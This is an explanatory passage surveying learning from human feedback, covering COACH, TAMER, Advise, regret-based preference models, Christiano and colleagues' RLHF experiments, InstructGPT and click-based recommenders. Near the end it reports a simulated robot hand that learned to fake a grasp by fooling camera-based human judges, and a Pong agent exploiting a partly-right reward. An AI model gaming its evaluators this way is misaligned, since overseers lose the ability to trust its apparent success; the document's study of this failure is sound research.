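| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most people praised the step if their dog had been bad and punished it if their dog had been alright or good. The results for the bad dogs differed significantly from those for the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

This is good evidence that a learner's past affects how people judge it. It fits less well with the idea that people judge only improvement, because an alright dog that repeats its usual detour has gotten neither better nor worse and should get a response near 0. Its trainers may have been punishing it for failing to improve. The researchers also announced each dog's standard in advance, which drew attention to it and may have strengthened the effect.

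### The advantage function

COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the action's value under the current policy. V is the average value of the actions the policy might take in that situation, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an action is worth 5. If the learner averages 3 in that situation, the action's advantage is +2. If the learner later improves to an average of 6, the same action's advantage falls to −1.

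The formula also explains why trainers stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. If a learner chooses equally often between an action worth 5 and one worth 1, it averages 3, so the better action has an advantage of +2. Once the learner picks the better action 90% of the time, it averages 4.6 and the advantage is only 0.4. At 100% the advantage is 0, which corresponds to no feedback.

Unlike the optimal advantage that Knox and colleagues used to explain comparisons, COACH's version changes whenever the policy does.

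### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

COACH adapts a standard family of algorithms called actor-critic methods. In these, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback, f, instead:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here θ is the list of numbers that determines the policy π, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability makes up for rare actions getting feedback less often.

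Suppose a policy keeps one score per action, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and currently gives two actions 50% each. The trainer responds to the first action with f = +2, and α is 0.1. That action's score rises by 0.1 and the other's falls by 0.1, which raises the first action's probability to 55%. If the trainer does nothing, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

If f equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. In practice trainers can't see the learner's probabilities, so they must estimate its usual behaviour by watching.

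Like TAMER, COACH has to handle late feedback. On the TurtleBot robot, it applied each signal to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and, in shrinking amounts, to the actions before that. The trainer could send −1, +1 or +4. For the two smaller signals, the share given to earlier actions halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4 it took nearly four minutes to halve, so this button rewarded almost everything the robot had recently done. The right delay varies with the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which describes a neural-network version of COACH, used a delay of just over one second.

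### Five behaviours for a TurtleBot

One of the researchers trained the TurtleBot with a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot used a camera to find a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer tried to teach, each in under two minutes.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but retreating when it was near. It failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. One was to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. For the other, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball and then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder. With COACH, a single +4 at the end reinforced the whole journey, and the robot could then find the cylinder without the ball. TAMER had no way to reward such a long history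 of actions.

The demonstration shows that COACH can cope with fast decisions and noisy images. It is weak evidence about how the two algorithms compare for other trainers, because the only trainer had helped design COACH and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was built to use.

### How praise can undo a lesson

TAMER also tended to forget earlier lessons during these sessions, and MacGlashan and colleagues built a simple case to show why. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

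Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 10 for staying and 4 for moving. The trainer's +1 is praise, but it is well below 10, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. If that prediction drops below 4, moving becomes the preferred action. COACH avoids this problem because any positive signal makes the action more likely.

A trainer who gradually reduces rewards as the learner improves could teach TAMER to abandon behaviour the trainer is pleased with. TAMER ignores silence, which protects it when trainers stop responding but not when they give smaller rewards.

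### Trainers who don't judge by improvement

COACH's guarantee applies to trainers whose feedback resembles the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers two other kinds of trainer. One gives the immediate reward for each action, and the other gives 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other.

They found that COACH could converge to a poor policy with either kind of feedback, because it does not use a discount factor, γ. In their example, one route gives a reward of about 4 immediately and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 immediately. The second route is better if γ is below 0.6, but COACH chooses the first regardless. Their revised algorithm, E-COACH, multiplies feedback at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local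 optimum.

In a simulated grid world, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards. The trainers were programs, so the test doesn't show which kind people give. Shah and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' finding that people rarely give immediate rewards of this sort.

The proof also implies a weakness, because E-COACH maximises the discounted sum of whatever feedback it receives. If a trainer's praise creates a positive circuit, like the loop through the flowerbeds in Ho and colleagues' garden, E-COACH with a high γ should learn to repeat the circuit too.

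### Counting "right" and "wrong"

A different approach is to treat feedback as evidence about which action is correct. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, developed an algorithm called Advise that does this. Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz, who had built Sophie's Kitchen, were among its designers. Advise keeps a count of the labels for each action in each situation:

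P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

C is the probability that any one label is correct, and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives an 80% probability that the action is right, and two give 94%. If the trainer is barely better than chance (C = 0.55), two "right" labels give only 60%. The agent also learns action probabilities from the game's score, and it multiplies these by the probabilities from the labels to choose an action.

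Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program acting as the trainer. The table shows how much feedback improved on learning from the game score alone, as a share of the highest possible score:

| Simulated trainer | Game | Advise | Best of three rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 |
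| Labels every action, always correctly | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% correctly | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% correctly | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Advise was also the safest choice. Its worst result across all eight tests was −0.01, while one rival fell to −2.87. It was robust partly because it was given the trainer's reliability, which a developer would not normally know.

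Advise gives old and new labels equal weight. This suits a trainer with fixed standards, but it would produce wrong estimates from feedback that depends on the learner's current policy, like the dog trainers' feedback. Suppose an action earns five "rights" while the learner is still bad and three "wrongs" after it has improved. The difference is 2, so with C at 0.8, Advise still assigns a 94% probability that the action is right.

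### Working out what silence means

COACH learns nothing from silence, but Loftin and colleagues' algorithms learn from it by estimating how often a trainer praises correct actions and punishes wrong ones. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions but punishes only 10% of wrong ones. Silence then follows 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the probability that it was right to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If the trainer instead praises 10% of correct actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, silence raises that probability to 82%.

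Loftin and colleagues' *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) reported user studies in which people used a variety of strategies for giving feedback. On a task with single, unconnected choices, the paper's algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as numbers.

Loftin and colleagues did not account for trainers whose strategy changes as the learner improves. A trainer may praise nearly every correct action at first, then stop because the learner has mastered the task. An algorithm that still assumes the old habits will treat the silence as evidence of mistakes. To interpret silence correctly, a learner would have to track both the trainer's habits and the trainer's opinion of its progress.

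*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main theoretical contribution of this research as recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. The experiments support that conclusion, but they don't identify a single correct way to interpret feedback instead.

### Comparing clips by regret

Comparisons remove one of these difficulties because when two clips start from the same situation, the baseline V(s) is the same for both and cancels out. A rater choosing between two answers to one prompt therefore doesn't need to consider how good the chatbot usually is.

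Raters may still differ in what they compare. The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made for their robots and game-playing agents, is that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each one. The Bradley-Terry model uses this sum, the partial return R, as the clip's score.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, proposes that people compare regret, G, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The probability that someone prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

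P = 1 / (1 + e^(G₁ − G₂)), where G = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)]

V* is the value of behaving as well as possible from a given point. This version of G applies when actions have predictable results. When results depend on chance, G is the sum of each action's shortfall from the best action, which removes the effect of luck.

The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Suppose the scrape costs 5 points, a crash would cost 100, and the scrape was the best outcome still possible in the second clip:

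| | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, R | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret, G | 100 | 0 |

The partial-return formula predicts that more than 99% of people will prefer the first clip. The regret formula predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the second, which seems much more plausible.

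Knox and colleagues also proved that choices based on regret contain enough information, given unlimited data, to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original. Choices based on partial return sometimes do not. For example, suppose someone can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. Someone comparing outcomes will always rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. The gamble is only worth taking if the prize is above 10, so these rankings don't determine whether to take it. This proof about partial return assumes that people never choose inconsistently. People's choices are ordinarily noisy, and then how often they make each choice also gives information about how much better one outcome is.

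### The delivery-van experiment

To find out which formula describes people better, the researchers had participants compare short clips of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Before comparing clips, participants learned these rules and drove the van themselves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

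| Formula | Average penalty for its predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The penalty is the same one used to fit reward models, so lower is better. Regret did better, but its penalty of 0.57 means it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of only 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Participants could also answer "same", and neither formula can score below 0.69 on those answers, so both look somewhat worse than they would on clear choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the values of the start and end positions still affected people's choices (p < 0.0001). This supports the regret model's main idea more directly than the small gap in penalties does.

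With only about 18 to 90 choices to learn from, the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return formula did. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return formula, which had performed worse than random driving without that data.

The participants knew the exact rewards and had practised the task, so they were better able than most people to recognise good driving. According to the paper, the regret model will fit less well when people lack expertise.

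### Training a policy without a reward model

If people compare regret, a developer can skip the reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a known result for policies that are trained to keep their choices varied as well as to earn reward. For such a policy, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability:

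A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Here α controls how varied the choices are. Substituting this into the regret formula gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. Training then adjusts the policy to make people's actual choices likely, which requires no reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose that α and γ are both 1, and that the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for a product of 0.3. If the product for the other clip is 0.1, the method predicts that people will prefer the first clip 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of the time. The method also avoids the arbitrary constant that allows loops with positive totals to appear in fitted rewards. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so training can't raise all the scores together.

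Hejna and colleagues compared their method, contrastive preference learning, with P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it. On six simulated robot-arm tasks with one comparison per pair of clips, their method did better on five when it received exact positions, and about as well on most when it received images. Training from images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL. A program generated the preferences using regret, so the tests show that the method works when preferences follow regret, as it assumes.

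The results with human preferences were mixed. These tests used 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots, and a higher score is better:

| Robot and data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert runs | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, runs from earlier training | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, including expert runs | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
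| Hopper, runs from earlier training | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Preference Transformer is another method that fits a reward model first. Contrastive preference learning was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did badly on the second because the one person who supplied those preferences followed rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. That is plausible, but it also means that the method can do badly when people judge by something other than regret.

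### Regret and language models

The choice between the two formulas makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that they give identical predictions when both clips start in the same place, end the task and have predictable results. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used way to train a language model on comparisons without a reward model. It is the special case of contrastive preference learning in which each clip is one action and both clips start from the same situation.

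The formulas differ when a conversation continues. A rater may prefer a clarifying question to an immediate answer because the question should lead to a better answer later. If the fitted scores are advantages, they already include that benefit, and Knox and colleagues note that existing training programs need no changes. But a developer who wants to add up rewards over a conversation would need to fit them with the regret formula, and the known methods for this are hard to apply to large models. Contrastive preference learning could make it easier to train on whole conversations, though Hejna and colleagues knew of no suitable dataset of multi-turn comparisons in 2023.

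More recent work accepts the criticism of partial return but doesn't always adopt regret. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the van experiment as a reason not to simulate human choices by adding up rewards within short clips. It instead compares complete runs, where total reward is a more reasonable guide, but this makes it harder to identify which actions mattered.

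*SP3O* (2026) challenges the regret model's assumption that people know what the best behaviour would be. Its formula still includes what happens after a clip ends, but assumes that the rater expects the learner to continue with its current policy. Raters need to know less for this, since they can learn how a system behaves by watching it. As in COACH, a clip's value then depends on what the learner currently does. For example, a rater who has seen a chatbot ask good questions and then ignore the replies would have little reason to prefer a response that asks another question.

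## Choosing between two motions: robots and game agents trained on comparisons

TAMER and COACH need a trainer who can score a robot's actions while it moves. During the 2010s, other researchers gave people the easier task of choosing the better of two motions.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, explain why scores and demonstrations often fail in robotics. People find it hard to say how much reward a motion deserves. They also struggle to demonstrate some motions, such as those of a robot arm with many joints or a car that drives aggressively. Demonstrations can mislead even when people can give them. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a learner generally can't reliably infer which reward a demonstrator had in mind, and that people often don't demonstrate what they want a machine to do. For example, a driver who brakes late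 may still want a self-driving car to brake early.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that learning from comparisons alone is very inefficient, because each answer supplies little information and a reward function can have many parameters. Their method combines comparisons with demonstrations, even poor ones. In simulations, it learned more efficiently than a standard method that used only comparisons, and people who tried it preferred it to one that used only demonstrations.

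### Ranking whole runs and single actions

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag set out to train swarm robots, which are small, cheap robots that work in large groups. The task is hard to demonstrate because a person can't take the place of one robot and often doesn't know what each robot should do for the group to succeed. But an expert can still say which of two attempts went better.

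In their method, the robot carries out a policy and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The system describes each run by how the robot spent its time. It groups similar sensor and motor readings together and records the share of the run, μ, that the robot spent in each group. A run's score is a weighted sum of these shares:

J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

The system looks for the smallest weights that put each run at least 1 point above every run the expert ranked below it, with a penalty for pairs that miss this margin. Suppose one run spent 60% of its time following a wall and 40% spinning on the spot, while another spent 20% and 80%. If the expert prefers the first, the weights become 1.25 for following the wall and −1.25 for spinning. The runs then score 0.25 and −0.75.

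The robot uses this formula to judge variations on its policy and shows the expert only the most promising one. In a simulated maze, it reached the goal after showing an average of 39 policies, compared with 140 without the learned formula. A program played the expert in these tests, preferring whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, so they don't show how well the method works when a human makes mistakes. *APRIL* (2012), by the same researchers, added a way of choosing which run to show next and needed only a couple of dozen rankings.

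Also in 2011, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared single actions instead, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. Their system simulated the outcome of each action in a given situation and learned from the results to rank the actions. It could learn from a pair of mediocre actions even when no action was clearly the best, which mattered more as the number of actions grew. In two standard control problems, its success rate stayed roughly constant as the number of actions rose to 17, while methods that learned only from a clear winner succeeded less often.

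Their other test was a simulation of chemotherapy. Earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60. Cheng and colleagues replaced such numbers with a rule for comparing two treatments:

- A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that the patient does not.
- If the patient survives both, a treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size, and better on one of them.
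- Otherwise, the system leaves the pair unranked.

The learned policy adjusted the monthly dose to the patient's condition, and no random mixture of fixed doses could beat it on both measures. But the comparisons came from the simulation, not from doctors. The rule also does not specify how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour, which doctors often have to decide.

### Short clips and well-chosen questions

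Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that an expert who ranks complete runs may be reacting to only one part of them. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short clips instead. Both clips in a pair started from the same situation, and most lasted 10 to 20 time steps.

Their system assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that is closer to it. For any candidate policy, let d₁ and d₂ be the average distances between the two clips and what that policy would have done from the same start. The probability that the expert chooses clip 1 is then

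P = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ sets how often the expert errs. When the two distances are equal, the probability is 50%. The system keeps a large sample of candidate policies that fit the expert's answers so far.

Wilson and colleagues used this sample to choose questions in two ways. In "query by disagreement", they drew two candidate policies and chose a question about a situation in which the two behave differently. In "expected belief change", they compared many possible questions and chose the one whose answer should alter the sample most. The second method did slightly better in three of four tasks but took about ten times as long to compute.

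The expert in these tests was again a program. In Mountain Car, its answers to 50 questions chosen by expected belief change were as useful as its answers to more than 500 random ones. Random questions tended to show pairs of clips that were hard to tell apart, and later questions resembled earlier ones. Choosing questions also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart, but it made little difference in the other two tasks. With a swinging robot gymnast, 25 random questions were already enough. In riding a bicycle, random questions usually showed one policy that was clearly better. Choosing questions carefully therefore helps only when random ones would waste the expert's time.

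### Removing unlikely rewards

Sadigh and colleagues applied the idea to reward functions. Their system keeps a probability distribution over the weights a person might give to different features of a motion, and chooses the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most of that distribution.

For example, a self-driving car might be behind a slow lorry, with only two candidate rewards for its behaviour. The "hurried" reward gives 3 points for overtaking, 1 for staying behind and 1 for swerving onto the verge. The "cautious" reward gives 1, 3 and −1 for the same actions. Each candidate starts with a weight of 0.5. After a person chooses between two of the actions, the system multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that choice under that candidate, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

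| Question | Chance of "overtake" if hurried | Chance of "overtake" if cautious | Weight the answer should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake or stay behind? | 88% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Overtake or swerve? | 88% | 88% | 0.21 |

If the person answers "overtake" to the question about staying behind, the weights fall to 0.44 and 0.06, which removes half of the total weight. The answer "stay behind" also removes half. The question about swerving removes only 0.21 on average, because the likely answer removes 0.12 and the unlikely answer, which has a 12% chance, removes 0.88. The system therefore asks about staying behind. If the person says "overtake", the hurried reward has 88% of the remaining weight, and a second such answer would raise this to 98%.

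This simple version of the rule can rate a useless question as highly as a good one. If the two motions are identical, each candidate gives both answers a 50% chance. Any answer then removes half the weight, as much as the best question in the table, but it removes the weight equally from both candidates, so the system learns nothing. People also can't answer such questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) aims to choose questions that are easy for the person to answer as well as informative for the algorithm.

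A working system has to consider a continuous range of weights instead of two candidates. Sadigh and colleagues' system also constructs its own pairs of motions, which must obey the physics of the car and take account of other moving vehicles. In simulated driving, it found the right reward faster than versions that asked random questions or chose from ready-made motions. The researchers then tried it with people, who had to wait while the system computed each question. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the wait by choosing several questions at once (*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2018).

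### Neural networks and two-second clips

These methods suited small tasks, or tasks where a designer could list the features that mattered. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, which let them train agents to play Atari games from the screen images.

The agent practised, trying to maximise the predicted reward, while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model learned from their answers. Because the agent did not have to wait for people, it could practise for thousands of hours with only a few hours of their viewing time.

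Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. Contractors could pick either clip, call it a tie, or say that they couldn't tell, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, but used less than ten times as much human time because the clips were so short.

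A clip's score is its partial return, the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for its steps. If P₁ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers clip 1, training minimises

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂]

where P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie both are 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

The researchers made three additions to this basic method:

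- **Allowance for random answers.** They assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the probability became 0.05 + 0.9P₁. Without this, a careless answer can do great damage. If one clip scores 8 points more than the other and the person picks the other by mistake, the penalty is 8.0. With the allowance, it is 3.0.
- **An ensemble.** They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their predictions after putting them on the same scale.
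- **Query selection.** They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as people could judge, and showed the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. If the models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, a person's answer should settle something. If all three say 50%, the clips are probably just equally good.

The researchers also hid other hints about the goal from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and hid the ends of games, because a game that ends when the player dies reveals that dying is bad. The agent therefore experienced each game as one continuous task. Knox and Stone had found that far-sighted learning from human reward works best in such tasks. Christiano and colleagues used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995, but their stated reason for hiding the endings was to avoid giving the agent hints.

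Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it. They were told to consider only what they saw happen in the clip, not how the agent had got there. This meant comparing clips by the rewards inside them, as the formula assumes. The method's success is therefore weaker evidence about how people compare clips without such instructions, which is what the regret model is meant to describe.

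### Results on robots and Atari games

The agents had to learn eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole. With 700 answers, they nearly matched agents trained on the programmed reward. The researchers also tested answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful.

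Agents trained on 1,400 programmed answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier. A four-legged robot learned more from human answers than from programmed ones, apparently because the researchers had told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

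The seven Atari games were harder. With programmed answers, the results varied widely:

| Game | Compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Equal or close, with as few as 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually close, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Difficult to learn by either method |

Agents trained on 5,500 human answers usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of programmed answers, or slightly worse. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, human feedback worked better than the game's score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, but contractors also rewarded it for getting closer to other cars.

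Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks, so the comparisons between human and programmed answers are rough. The overall result is still convincing, because the agents learned most of these tasks from 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 answers, given in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, and the backflip it produced was less elegant. Other agents learned to run on one leg and to keep level with other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. The researchers, who knew both the goal and the algorithm well, gave the feedback for these behaviours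 themselves.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Halving the number of answers would save less than a third of the total. Better ways of choosing questions matter more when the judges are experts or each judgement takes minutes.

### What happened without each part

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. These tests used programmed answers, which contain no careless mistakes.

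The most memorable failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. Early comparisons show an agent that plays badly, so a reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but they include few examples of what a better player should do next. As the agent improves, it enters situations that the comparisons didn't cover, and maximises a reward that is only partly right. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

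Their full method, however, concentrated the questions early in training. About a quarter of the comparisons for the robots came from an untrained policy, since the reward model had to be useful from the start, and the rate of questions then declined. For Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old ones did not outweigh new ones. TAMER's designers had also let recent feedback override older feedback, but they did so because they expected trainers to raise their standards. In these tests the standard never changed, and the agent's progress alone made the old comparisons inadequate.

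Choosing questions by disagreement was less reliable, and in some tasks it made performance worse than asking at random. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation. It measures how much the three models' predictions differ, not how much an answer would improve the agent's behaviour. The predictions might differ about a strange fall that the agent will never repeat, and an answer about it would be of little use. Together with Wilson and colleagues' mixed results, this suggests testing any such rule against random questions before relying on it.

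Clips worked much better than single images. For the robots, the researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons of single images to get the same results. Longer clips provided more information per answer but less per second of video. People needed some time to understand the situation in even a very short clip, while for longer clips their response time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which response time grew proportionally.

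The researchers also trained a reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. For the robots, comparisons worked much better, even though they contain less information, because the rewards varied greatly in size and exact totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had cut all rewards down to roughly the same size, neither approach was consistently better. Scores from people would have been less consistent than these exact totals, so comparisons probably have a larger advantage over human scores than this test shows.

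### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's account of the project describes a failure that these tests could not reveal. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video showing the scene from one side. The agent learned to hold the hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

The reward model correctly predicted what people would approve of, but their judgements were wrong because the picture did not show depth. More comparisons from the same camera would have produced more approval for the same false grasp. Query selection would not have helped much either, because it relies on disagreement among the reward models, and they should all learn to predict approval of the false grasp if people consistently approve of it.

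OpenAI solved this case by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier to judge how far away the hand was. The fix gave people better information without changing the learning algorithm. It also depended on somebody noticing the trick, which is easy when a hand closes on empty air but harder when the judge can't check the result. Kaufmann and colleagues list among the unresolved objections to RLHF that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

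Programmed answers based on the true reward avoid this error because they don't depend on a camera. Most experiments from Akrour and colleagues onwards use programmed judges, so they test how well a system learns from answers but not whether the answers are right.

### What language-model developers kept

InstructGPT was trained in the same basic way as Christiano and colleagues' agents, with a reward model fitted to comparisons and a policy trained to score well on it. People compared complete answers instead of clips, and the reward model gave each answer one score instead of adding up a reward for every step.

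The developers used one reward model instead of an ensemble, and did not choose pairs by how much reward models disagreed about them. Having contractors rank several answers at once saved reading time, but the reward model may already have been able to predict many of the resulting comparisons.

They also mostly stopped collecting new comparisons during training, even though the Pong agent had played badly without them. Language models can tolerate this better than the Atari agents could. An Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random, so its early clips show almost nothing like good play. A language model trained on written examples already produces many reasonable answers for people to compare.

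Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty when they applied the method to language models in 2019. The penalty provides further protection by keeping the policy near the answers that people judged. Christiano and colleagues' agents had no such reference point, since staying close to random play would have stopped them from learning. The penalty also limits how much a language model can improve, while new comparisons let the reward model learn from the new kinds of answers the policy produces. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic brought back the 2017 method's practice of collecting new comparisons during training, with weekly updates.

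## News and video recommenders that learn from clicks

Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch two clips and choose one, but most people who give feedback to a website don't know they are doing so. The site records their clicks on search results, headlines and videos. Because the site decides what people see and in what order, a click reflects those decisions as well as the user's taste.

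### Where people look and what they click

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) measured the effect of the order of search results by tracking people's eyes while they used Google. In the first part of the study, 34 students at Cornell University looked up the answers to ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. Five judges later saw the same results in shuffled order and ranked them by how promising they looked.

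The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Either they trusted Google's order, or Google had simply put the better result first. To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly altered some of their pages. One group saw the top two results swapped, and another saw the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected anything. The table counts the pages on which students clicked exactly one of the top two results:

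| Page | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

In Google's order, the better result got 19 of 20 clicks when it came first and 2 of 7 when it came second. If only relevance mattered, its share would be the same in both positions. Joachims and colleagues call this effect of position trust bias. They also found a quality bias. On reversed pages, students clicked on results that the judges had ranked lower, because they were choosing from a worse selection.

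A click is therefore a poor sign that a result is good, but it can still show that one result is better than another. Suppose someone clicks on the third result but not the second. People mostly read from the top down, so this person probably saw the second result and passed over it, even though Google had ranked it higher. The click is weak evidence about the fourth result, because the person may not have looked at it.

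Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first part of the study. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy was similar on swapped pages (79.6%) and reversed pages (83.0%), which suggests that the method works despite both biases.

Another rule, which compares a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it, scored 84.1% when results appeared in Google's order. This is less impressive than it looks, because Google's order was usually right, so always clicking the first result would have scored 62.4%.

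The better rule is also limited because it only produces preferences for a lower result over a higher one. Reversing the order of results on every page would satisfy all of these preferences, so a learner needs something else to keep good results at the top.

### Learning from pairs of items

An online shop's records show what each customer bought, but not whether they passed over other items because they disliked them or because they never saw them. Some earlier recommenders were trained to predict 1 for every purchase and 0 for everything else. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that a model that did this perfectly would be useless, because it would give 0 to every item it could still recommend.

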